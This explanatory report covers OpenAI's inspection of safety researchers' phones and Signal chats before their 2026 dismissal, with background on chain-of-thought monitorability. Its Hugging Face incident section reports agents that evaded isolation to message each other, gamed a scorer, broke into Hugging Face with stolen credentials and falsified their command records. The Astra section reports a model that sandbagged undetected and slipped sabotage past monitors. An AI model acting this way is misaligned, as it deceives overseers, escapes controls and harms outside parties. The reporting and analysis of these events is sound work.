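# OpenAI's Inspection of Safety Researchers' Phones and Signal Chats Before Their Firing in Autumn 2026

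## The researchers, their outside contacts and the leak OpenAI was looking for

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The company suspected them of passing details of its internal model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly through the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. In September, OpenAI's security staff had asked all three to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI said publicly that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The three deny breaking any rules.

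In late July and August, Greenblatt had worked in OpenAI's offices as a member of an outside investigation, and Korbak had been the company's technical contact for it. OpenAI had therefore arranged some of the contact between Greenblatt and its safety researchers itself, before its security staff went looking for a leak.

### The three researchers and Ryan Greenblatt

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their own careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies the week after their dismissal. They were describing themselves in the middle of a dispute, though OpenAI could easily contradict the jobs and dates they list if they were wrong.

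Korbak wrote his doctoral thesis on aligning language models (getting them to behave as people intend) through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. He then applied those techniques at Anthropic, a rival developer, before joining OpenAI to work on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is central to this affair. He co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor.

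Balesni was a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, which started in 2023, and studied misaligned behaviour in AI systems there. According to the letter, he was among the first people to notice models becoming aware that they were being tested. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability, and took part in the company's investigation of the July incident.

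Wang first joined OpenAI in 2019 as a policy research intern. She later led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. In 2025 she returned to OpenAI to co-lead its programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, took its key word from her.

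*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists Greenblatt’s post in August 2026 as Chief Scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. None of these accounts describes him as an OpenAI employee. For the July incident he worked under contract to METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. His dealings with OpenAI staff went beyond that job. Redwood Research’s *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of an OpenAI safety study, thanks many OpenAI staff for discussion and names Greenblatt as a substantial contributor.

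### Chain of thought and monitorability

Reasoning models write out a series of working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Suppose a company tells a model to repair a program that fails an automated test. The model first writes that the test tries only three inputs, and that storing the three right answers would take less effort than finding the fault. It then stores those answers, and the program passes. Someone who reads the chain of thought can tell that the fault is still there, even though the test result suggests the program has been repaired.

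Monitorability is how well people or software can detect what a model is doing or planning by reading its chain of thought. It is high in the example, but would be low if the model came up with the same trick without writing it down, or disguised it with a harmless-looking explanation.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* publicly argued for protecting this property in July 2025. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they started the paper before joining OpenAI and that two of them were lead authors. It had around forty authors, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Some worked at the large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta), others at the UK AI Security Institute or at Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. They described monitorability as a fragile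 opportunity and asked developers to build standard tests for it, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model), and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

It is fragile because the readable text is a by-product of a limit on the model. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each token passes once through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers from the layer below, which nobody can read as language. One pass allows only a limited number of calculation steps, so on a hard problem the model has to write intermediate results as text and take them back in. A model that could do more calculation between written tokens would have less need to write those results out.

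A change in a model's architecture, the internal design that companies guard as a trade secret, can bring that about. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes one such design, the looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. It feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before the model writes anything. The design is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less. Reasoning that the model doesn't write out is also harder for a competitor to copy.

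People disagree about how much a loop hides. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a visible chain of thought. He says it adds calculation before the next token, as making a model bigger does. The September 2026 essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* likewise argues that a model that runs through 32 layers twice is in principle no harder to monitor than one that runs through 64 layers once. On this view, the thing to watch is depth, the number of consecutive calculation steps a model can take without writing. The essay's remaining concern is that a developer can train a looped model with few loops and increase the number afterwards, which is impossible with ordinary layers.

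### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, models that act through software tools, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a given flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents ran on several models, mainly an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues, who carried out METR's investigation, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another discovered a way to leave messages through a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had impossible tasks because the given flaw did not allow a break-in, and they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a hub for AI models, and Chan reports that they used stolen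 credentials to enter its servers. OpenAI asked METR to work out what the agents had done, how they had collaborated and how they had reasoned about it. The scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned repairs. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It also found that they had researched ways to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had at some point substituted a different command for the one it appeared to run, always on a small scale.

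An investigation like this one requires the two sides to talk a great deal. METR's team of three, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Greenblatt, had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to settle questions about how it had put together the data and then to supply a fuller set, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought. The company also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and the two sides negotiated the wording that marked each removal. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed thirty into the public report for intellectual property reasons. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's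 own analysis.

Somebody inside OpenAI had to answer the questions, find the data and judge what was too sensitive to hand over. Korbak was the technical contact, and he has said that talking to METR was his job. Korbak and colleagues add that the company was writing its rules for such work while the work was going on. Three visits in under three weeks, with drafts and redactions to agree, would be hard to manage through occasional formal letters, so the record supports their account of frequent contact. There is less support for the range of subjects discussed. METR's published scope concerns the behaviour and reasoning of the agents in July, and a discussion of how OpenAI was designing its next model would need some other justification.

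### The campaign to keep chains of thought readable

The July attack also strengthened the 2025 argument. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. OpenAI said it had since begun examining its agents' chains of thought much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

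Korbak, Balesni and Wang wanted more than closer reading of current models. According to Free Press Journal's summary, The Wall Street Journal describes a campaign inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of the Wall Street Journal article, opens by describing the three as fighting for the same two aims. Both accounts come from one newspaper, so they count as one piece of evidence. The letter gives the details from the campaigners' side.

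Balesni's role extended furthest beyond the company. He was managing what the letter calls cross-company work on commitments to prevent a loss of monitorability. The letter also refers to limits on developing architectures that nobody can monitor. The work involves several companies because a developer that gives up a cheaper design to keep its models readable is at a competitive disadvantage if its rivals adopt that design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki in September that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. He wanted an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

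Such a standard is difficult to write without saying something about model designs. Two companies that agree to cap the depth of their models must first agree on what counts as depth, and each will want to know roughly how deep the other's models are. The letter, which gives Balesni's side of the story, concedes that the effort depended on extensive communication with outsiders. It says that he worked in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Pachocki was saying in public that he too wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable models, so the aim of the effort, at least, did not go against the leadership.

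The campaigners seemed to be getting the outside scrutiny they wanted. According to the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI inspected the researchers' phones later that month.

### The September article about Astra

The technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on Tuesday 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved Astra's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The article compared the technique to a method that Geiping and colleagues had published in 2025, in which a model can pass through the same layers dozens of times. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping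 technique*, a newsletter summary from the same day, adds that OpenAI had limited its use of the method so that Astra's chain of thought stayed legible. Researchers inside and outside the company still worried that rivals would not observe the same limit.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied within hours, complaining of "confused reporting" and saying that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. His reply limited the claim but did not deny that Astra uses loops. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed The Information's account. Korbak and Balesni soon posted statements similar to Pachocki's, so in public they were calming the alarm. Greenblatt pressed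 further, asking whether the low depth was just a setting that OpenAI could raise, and whether the design would make much deeper models a natural next step.

Greenblatt's reason came from the July investigation, in which agents had falsified some of their commands but revealed this in their chains of thought. He argued that with enough hidden reasoning, such agents could build an elaborate false record without leaving any written sign of the plan.

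OpenAI then published its own measurements with Astra's release on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists a fall in monitorability from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among the main facts about Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of the overall change as "a substantial decrease". Astra was better at controlling what went into its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1% according to Forkast, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also reported that it had found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less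 often than Sol.

The news article and the company's tests agree that Astra is harder to monitor, but they differ on the cause. Pachocki attributed the decline to reasons that did not depend on changes of architecture. In an essay that the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, he wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI had announced the decline by 3 September, so it was no longer secret. However, according to Free Press Journal, the company suspected that someone had leaked Astra's design to The Information and began an inquiry to find out who. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they did not leak it.

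### Dates from July to the article

- **8 July 2026:** Agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs set up the message board through which they later organise the attack.
- **11–13 July:** The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak.
- **29–31 July:** Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work at OpenAI's offices for the first time.
- **5–6 August:** They return to ask how OpenAI compiled the data.
- **15–16 August:** They make a third visit, to study a fuller set of transcripts.
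- **26 August:** METR publishes its report.
- **1 September:** The Information publishes its article on Astra's design.

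## The Wall Street Journal's account of the inspections and dismissals

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. On 22 October, in "The Signal Chats That Cost OpenAI Researchers Their Jobs", the newspaper described how the company's security staff had inspected the researchers' phones about a week before the dismissals.

### From the suspicion to the dismissals

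According to the Journal, the inquiry began with The Information's September article about Astra. OpenAI suspected that its researchers had told Greenblatt about the design and that he had told The Information. Later in September, security staff called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. The staff found conversations with Greenblatt, and some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a chosen time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them, and they were escorted out of the building.

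Free Press Journal repeats the part about the phones. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, a longer retelling in Italian published on 25 October, covers the alleged leak in more detail but omits the phones. Neither mentions the 2 p.m. meetings or the escort. Both rely on The Wall Street Journal, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The dismissals have firmer support because OpenAI acknowledged them in a statement that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

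| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI suspects that design details reached The Information through Greenblatt | The company, according to Punto Informatico; Greenblatt denies it under his own name |
| Security staff ask the three to unlock their phones, then to show their Signal chats | The Journal; Free Press Journal names no informant |
| Staff find chats with Greenblatt, some with disappearing messages | The company's security team, according to Free Press Journal, which names no individual |
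| About a week passes | The Journal; neither retelling gives the interval |
| OpenAI holds simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and has the three escorted out | The Journal; neither retelling includes it |
| OpenAI dismisses the three | The company, on the record |

Neither retelling cites a document for any of these steps, such as a written request to see the phones or a record of the meetings. Punto Informatico reports that, according to the researchers, OpenAI never told them in writing which sensitive information they had mishandled. The description of the phone meetings must have come from someone who attended them or heard about them from a participant, and that source could be on either side. The researchers have an interest in making the meetings sound coercive, and the company in making them sound voluntary.

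The order of the two requests affects how much the researchers gave up. An employee who knows the company wants to see one conversation can open it and keep hold of the phone. If the security staff asked for the phones first and explained afterwards, the researchers had given access to everything on them before learning what the staff were looking for. Free Press Journal puts the unlocking first, but does not say whether the staff had already explained their purpose.

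The finding about disappearing messages does not cover all three researchers. Free Press Journal writes that "some of them" had been messaging an outside researcher. Punto Informatico names only Balesni and Korbak, who reportedly lost their jobs for using disappearing messages with Greenblatt. It gives a different reason for the firing of Wang, who had unintentionally read an executive's email and, according to the site, told nobody what was in it.

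Punto Informatico reports that Korbak and Greenblatt had worked together on METR's investigation and that Korbak used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt, so OpenAI was unlikely to have been surprised to find Greenblatt's name on Korbak's phone. The company needed to find out what they had told each other, but neither retelling quotes any messages.

### The date of the dismissals

Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, and Punto Informatico dates them to the beginning of the month. They probably took place at least a day earlier.

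The time of the meetings is the best clue to the date of the firings. A CBS News article last updated at 2:04 p.m. Eastern time on 1 October (11:04 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters) reports that the company had already parted ways with the three. If OpenAI fired them at 2 p.m. in San Francisco, it must have done so on an earlier day. A 2 p.m. meeting in New York on 1 October is also unlikely, since CBS News was revising an existing article four minutes later.

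The Journal's reporter also wrote on 22 October that OpenAI had fired the researchers "last month", meaning September. In a letter dated Thursday 8 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal "until last week". The previous calendar week ran from Monday 28 September to Sunday 4 October, so the two accounts together suggest that the firing took place between 28 and 30 September. This range is tentative because the researchers were dating a change of mood at the company, not the firing itself.

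Wednesday 30 September is the most likely date because the news came out the next morning, but Monday and Tuesday are also possible. Outlets that give 1 October seem to have mistaken the date of the Journal's first report for the date of the event.

Counting back about a week puts the phone inspections at roughly 21 to 23 September, about three weeks after The Information's article. It is unclear what OpenAI's investigators did in between. The company told CBS News that its inquiry had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, which suggests it had evidence beyond what an afternoon's inspection of three phones could provide, though it did not describe that evidence.

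Two of the researchers also criticised OpenAI in public during those weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), a review of the early coverage, collects the posts. On 9 September Wang warned of the danger of "speeding towards RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 11 or 12 September (outlets differ) Korbak posted that much of OpenAI's conduct made him unhappy, and that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so, which implies that the company had permitted the criticism. The inspections followed these posts, which could suggest retaliation, but the timing also fits OpenAI's account that a leak inquiry had been under way since the start of the month.

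### The reports of 1 and 22 October

The Journal's 1 October report drew on a statement from OpenAI and on unnamed sources, and their accusations differed. OpenAI's statement, which Bot Mutiny takes from TechCrunch, accused three people of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company added that they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". An employee could do either without sharing anything outside the company. According to Fox Business (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*), the Journal's sources made the more serious allegation that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

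The first version of the Journal's report did not name the researchers. Bot Mutiny, citing Gizmodo, says the Journal later added the three names and attributed them to anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter. TechCrunch wrote that it had not confirmed the names, and OpenAI's statements did not include them. The researchers confirmed their identities on 8 October by publishing a letter under their own names.

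The Journal's account of who received the information also changed, from an unnamed organisation on 1 October to Greenblatt by 22 October. Greenblatt had ties to both Redwood Research and METR, and Punto Informatico describes him as a member of METR's technical staff by late October. The later article therefore does not show which organisation the earlier sources meant, or whether they were loosely referring to Greenblatt himself. This matters because OpenAI had given METR confidential material but had no such arrangement with Redwood Research for the July investigation. None of the outlets that Bot Mutiny reviewed reported that METR was the recipient.

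By 22 October the accusation was much more specific. It now included a subject (the design of Astra), a messaging app and a suspected route to The Information, and it differed between researchers. Wang's case may explain why OpenAI's original statement referred to "accessing" information as well as handling it. Between the two reports, the company had defended its decision only in general terms. On 9 October, for example, Chan reported that it had cited a "breach of trust".

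The Journal's 22 October article also includes the researchers' responses to the accusation. Bot Mutiny had found no statement from any of them when it surveyed the coverage on 3 October, so the Journal article is a better guide to each side's position. But it adds less evidence of a leak than its detail suggests. For OpenAI's theory to hold, the researchers must have passed sensitive information to Greenblatt, and he must have passed it to The Information. Greenblatt denies both, and Punto Informatico cites nothing that contradicts him.

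### How other outlets overstated the case

The Journal presented the Signal chats as the cause of the firings in its headline, which said they "cost" the researchers their jobs. Free Press Journal repeated this in its headline, "OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats", although its article reports only that some of the three had been messaging Greenblatt and that the company gave a significant breach of trust as its reason.

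Punto Informatico does something similar in the summary under its headline, where it writes that OpenAI reportedly fired "the researchers" for sharing sensitive information through disappearing messages, although its article attributes Wang's dismissal to an email. The headline is a question, and the verb is in the conditional, which Italian newspapers use for unconfirmed claims. A reader relying on a quick translation could easily miss this hedging.

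Proving that the chats caused the dismissals would require showing that they contained information the researchers had no permission to share, and that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for sharing it. OpenAI's statement to CBS News refers to sensitive information and company procedures but does not mention Signal. The link between the chats and the dismissals comes from the Journal's later reporting, and Wang's case does not fit that explanation.

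Coverage of the 1 October report had similar problems. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their stories on the Journal's, as Bot Mutiny notes, so the number of articles overstates how many newsrooms found the story themselves. Sinkewicz wrote of researchers "accused of sharing" information, but Fox Business's title for the web page called it a "leak". The Washington Examiner's headline called the unnamed recipient an "AI safety advocacy group", while The Independent's called it an "AI safety firm". The first description would suggest a political motive and the second a commercial one, but the Journal's sources had supported neither description.

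Some of OpenAI's critics went further than the reporting supported. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," said Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, before anyone had reported what the information was. Bot Mutiny found no outlet in which the three had described themselves that way. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising group, blamed Sam Altman personally, but none of the news reports in the review said that Altman had made or approved the decision. The timing encouraged such readings, because earlier that week OpenAI had said it was scrapping the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and The New York Times had reported that executives brushed aside employees' warnings.

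### What the Journal's account leaves open

Free Press Journal writes that the security staff "asked" the researchers to unlock their phones. The Journal's account does not establish whether they could have refused, or what would have happened if they had. An employee called into a meeting with the security team during a leak inquiry may reasonably take a request as an order, particularly if someone mentions dismissal. The request would look quite different if the staff had told the researchers they were free to say no. Whether they could refuse also bears on whether the request was lawful.

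It is also unclear whether the staff only read the chats on the screen or also photographed them or transferred data from the phones. If they only read them, OpenAI's evidence may consist largely of what its employees remember or wrote down, and the researchers would have no identical record to check it against. If they made copies, OpenAI may still hold private messages from people who had nothing to do with the inquiry.

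Signal is the only app the account mentions. A personal phone usually also holds email, photographs and other people's messages, most of which can be opened once the phone is unlocked. The account does not establish whether the staff opened any of these or who held the phones during the inspections. A researcher who scrolled through a chat with Greenblatt while a colleague watched would have exposed far less than one who handed over the phone.

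It is also unclear whether OpenAI inspected anyone else's phone. Greenblatt had dealt with many people at the company, and others besides these three must have known about Astra's design. The results would be stronger evidence if the security staff inspected the phones of everyone who knew the design and had outside contacts, and found something troubling only on these three people's phones. If they inspected only these three, who were well-known internal campaigners, they could not have learned whether other employees also used disappearing messages with outsiders.

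## What an unlocked phone and disappearing messages can show

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security staff found chats with Greenblatt on the researchers' phones, some of which used disappearing messages. How strongly this suggests a leak depends on what remains on a phone when that setting is on, and on how many people use it with nothing to hide.

### How the timer works

Signal introduced disappearing messages in October 2016. In the announcement, *Disappearing messages for Signal* (2016), moxie0 explained that one timer covers everyone in a conversation and deletes both sent and received messages. According to Signal's help page, anyone in a chat can set or change the timer, though group administrators can restrict who does so. So if a researcher's phone showed a timer, Greenblatt could have set it. Free Press Journal reports only that some of the three were "reportedly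 using disappearing messages", which would be true whoever had set the timer.

The countdown runs separately on each person's phone. It starts for the sender when the message is sent, and for the recipient when they read it. Suppose a researcher sends a message at 9 a.m. on Monday with a one-day timer, and the recipient opens it at noon on Wednesday. The message disappears from the sender's phone at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and from the recipient's at noon on Thursday. Anyone who looked at both phones on Wednesday afternoon would find the message only on the recipient's. Someone who looked only at the sender's phone might find a reply without the message it answered.

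Signal's disappearing-message timer can be set to four weeks at most, which limits what OpenAI could have found. OpenAI inspected the phones around 21 to 23 September, so any disappearing message sent before about 24 August would already have been deleted. That includes any sent during METR's three visits to OpenAI, the last of which ended on 16 August. Whoever told The Information about Astra's design did so before its article came out on 1 September, so at most about a week of disappearing messages from the relevant period would have survived, and none if the timer was set to one week. The timer applies only to messages sent after someone turns it on, so earlier ones could have remained. Free Press Journal does not report how long the timers were or when they were turned on.

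Signal's *Embrace ephemerality with default disappearing messages* introduced a default timer that applies to every conversation the user starts. If a researcher had turned it on years ago, a timer in a chat with Greenblatt would reflect a general habit rather than a decision about that chat.

Signal recommends disappearing messages for saving storage space and for limiting how much history remains on a phone that its owner no longer has. It also warns that the timer does not protect against the other person in the chat, who can photograph the screen. The setting is therefore most useful to someone who trusts the recipient but worries about a third party getting hold of the phone, such as a thief, a border official or an employer looking for a leak.

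### What stays on the phone and on Signal's servers

When the timer runs out, the app deletes the message from the phone's storage. The marks showing whether the other person received and read it also disappear, according to Signal's notes on read receipts. The chat stays in the list under the contact's name, with a timer icon at the top, and an alert in the thread shows the time somebody chose. Newer messages remain until their own countdowns end, and messages sent before the timer was set remain unless someone deletes them by hand. The help page describes the setting as covering messages and does not mention voice calls, so call entries may stay as well.

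Signal cannot supply messages that have disappeared from a phone. It uses end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. According to Signal's *Government Requests*, this also covers calls, contacts and groups, and the service never collects much of the other data that messaging companies usually log. When a grand jury subpoena sought a user's name, address, correspondence, contacts, groups and call records, Signal could provide only the time the account was created and the date it last connected to the service. Another grand jury, in Washington, D.C., asked for just those two facts about 37 phone numbers, which Signal took as a sign that investigators were learning how little it holds. A last connection date shows that someone's app was working, but not whom they wrote to.

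### What a person can learn by looking

Someone with an unlocked phone can see that two people were in touch, how long the disappearing-message timer is, and any messages that survive. They can also check the privacy settings for a default timer, or the chat list to see whether conversations with friends and family have timers too. That comparison would be more informative than the icon in Greenblatt's chat alone. A timer on every conversation suggests habit, while a timer only on chats with outside AI researchers needs some other explanation. But security staff making this check would also see private conversations that had nothing to do with OpenAI.

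Someone inspecting the phone cannot learn what the vanished messages contained, how many there were or whether they included a document. Ten surviving messages could be a whole conversation or the end of a very long one.

The missing messages could have helped the researchers as easily as the company. The full thread might have shown Korbak and Greenblatt spending August arranging METR's visits and discussing transcripts, which would be Korbak's best defence, or Korbak describing Astra's architecture, which would be OpenAI's best evidence. The timer would have deleted the messages in either case, so an inspector in late September would see the same empty stretch of chat.

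### What a forensic copy would add

A forensic examiner copies a device's storage and studies it with specialised software, which recovers much more than a person can see on the screen. *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is an example. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive, Jing Wang, and its former head of hardware, Kun Huang, of taking its source code to a rival, AllRide. Huang swore he had no dealings with AllRide before 2 August 2018. His laptop showed that he had opened an AllRide account on 24 July, a few hours after visiting WeRide's code repository.

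The court later ordered Huang to surrender his devices by 26 March 2019. WeRide's examiner, Michael Kunkel, found 3,935 files or folders on Huang's AllRide laptop with creation or modification times on 24 or 25 March, the two days before the deadline. Some other files had dates in the future. Huang's lawyers argued that this discredited the whole analysis, but the court accepted Kunkel's explanation that such glitches are common.

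None of this brought back disappearing messages. AllRide's staff had used DingTalk, an app that can delete a message after the recipient reads it, and the company's witness confirmed that it had not recovered any of those messages. Because DingTalk is a different app from Signal and Kunkel was examining a laptop, the case is only a rough guide to what an examiner could get from the researchers' phones. A forensic copy would be unlikely to restore a disappeared Signal conversation, but it might turn up traces outside the app, such as a screenshot, a saved document or the text of a notification. It could also help show when someone turned on a timer.

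Running search terms on a phone is an alternative to scrolling through it or copying everything on it. In Waymo v. Uber, a dispute over self-driving technology, Uber demanded that its engineer Anthony Levandowski hand over two personal laptops for inspection and copying. Levandowski refused, and Uber later cited the refusal as a ground for firing him. His lawyers then agreed to run search terms on his computers and sent Uber the results. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2018), the searches found none of the files at issue. Waymo objected that they could have missed files inside encrypted containers. This kind of search keeps private material away from the employer and leaves a written record of the search terms, but it is no better than a forensic copy at finding messages that no longer exist.

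### From the setting to a leak

It is tempting to reason that people who leak secrets cover their tracks, so a person who covers their tracks is probably leaking. A worked example shows the problem. **The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.**

Suppose 1,000 employees of AI companies message outside researchers on Signal, 50 of them (5%) have leaked sensitive information, and 45 of those leakers (90%) use disappearing messages. If an investigator picks one of the 1,000 at random and finds the setting on, the chance that this person is a leaker depends on how many of the 950 non-leakers also use it.

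| Innocent contacts who use the setting | Leakers with it on | Innocent people with it on | Chance that a person with it on is a leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| 50% | 45 | 475 | about 9% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | about 32% |
| 2% | 45 | 19 | about 70% |

If half of innocent people use disappearing messages, finding the setting turned on raises the probability of a leak from 5% to about 9%. If only a tenth do, the probability rises to about 32%, which might justify further questions, but the person is still more likely to be innocent. It passes 50% only when fewer than about 5% of innocent people use the setting. If they use it as often as leakers do, the probability stays at 5%.

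The starting probability also matters, since OpenAI presumably did not choose these three people at random. If other evidence had already put the probability at 20%, finding the setting would raise it to about 31% if half of innocent contacts use it, or 69% if a tenth do. Either result would depend heavily on the earlier evidence.

The date someone turned on a timer could shift these numbers more than the timer's presence does. Many innocent people may have had one running for years. Far fewer would happen to turn one on in the week after The Information's article, when OpenAI was looking for the source, although a worried but innocent employee might. In the WeRide case, similar timing counted heavily against Huang, who returned a working personal laptop to an Apple store on the day Wang received a legal warning letter.

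### How common disappearing messages are

The evidence on this is thin. Two Uber officials testified that multiple teams there used Wickr, another app with self-deleting messages (Fortune, 2017). Richard Jacobs, a security analyst whom Uber had fired and who was then consulting for the company, testified that it had trained possibly dozens of employees to use such apps so that their conversations would not come out in expected lawsuits. Uber was allowed to reply at trial that Waymo had used them too, according to Zapproved, which sells software for legal evidence-gathering. So at least one large technology company used these apps across several teams almost a decade before OpenAI inspected the phones. By Jacobs's account, some people there used them to hide evidence, as an investigator would suspect.

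The US Department of Justice wrote in a January 2024 press release, *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties’ Preservation Obligations*, that companies' use of collaboration tools and self-deleting messages had increased in recent years. It named Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal. The release gives no figures, and two of those three products are ordinary office software, so it is a poor guide to how many people set their Signal messages to disappear.

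None of these sources gives a percentage for technology workers, or for AI safety researchers who talk to people at other organisations. People who choose Signal over ordinary text messages already care about privacy to some degree, and people who think about security for a living have more reason than most to limit what a stolen phone would reveal. So 50% is a more plausible guess than 10% for the innocent contacts in the example. If so, finding the setting on a researcher's phone is weak evidence of a leak.

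### When courts hold vanished messages against someone

American courts do not presume from a deletion setting alone that missing messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them. In the federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can presume that the missing material was unfavourable, or end the case, only after finding that the party intended to prevent its use in the lawsuit.

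The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues, once a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have foreseen the lawsuit. The suit need not be imminent, but a distant possibility is not enough. In Fortune's report, Julia Brickell, a lawyer at the legal discovery firm H5, called the timing "a knotty question" but said that choosing an app specifically to hide information from a lawsuit one knew was coming would be "foul from the start".

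Uber had trouble with this test because the court found that the company had actually foreseen Waymo's suit in January 2016, when it began to acquire Levandowski's start-up and hired litigation lawyers to advise on the risk. The following month, Uber signed terms that covered what the parties called "super duper litigation" by Waymo. Uber relied on this expectation when it wanted to keep documents confidential, then denied it when Waymo accused the company of destroying evidence.

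In Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, Judge William Alsup limited how Waymo could use Uber's use of Wickr, a disappearing-message app, at trial. According to BuzzFeed News' *The Legal Consequences Of Sending Disappearing Messages At Work*, Waymo could mention the app as a possible reason why it had not found more evidence, but not just to make Uber look bad. Uber could present its legitimate business reasons for using such apps. *Focus on Ethics & Civility*, a legal article, describes the ruling as a sanction against Uber, whereas BuzzFeed News writes that Alsup could have imposed a sanction for the messages and chose not to. Zapproved reports that he waited to hear Waymo's case before deciding whether Uber had meant to destroy evidence. He never had to decide, because the companies settled four days into the trial, with Waymo taking a $245 million stake in Uber.

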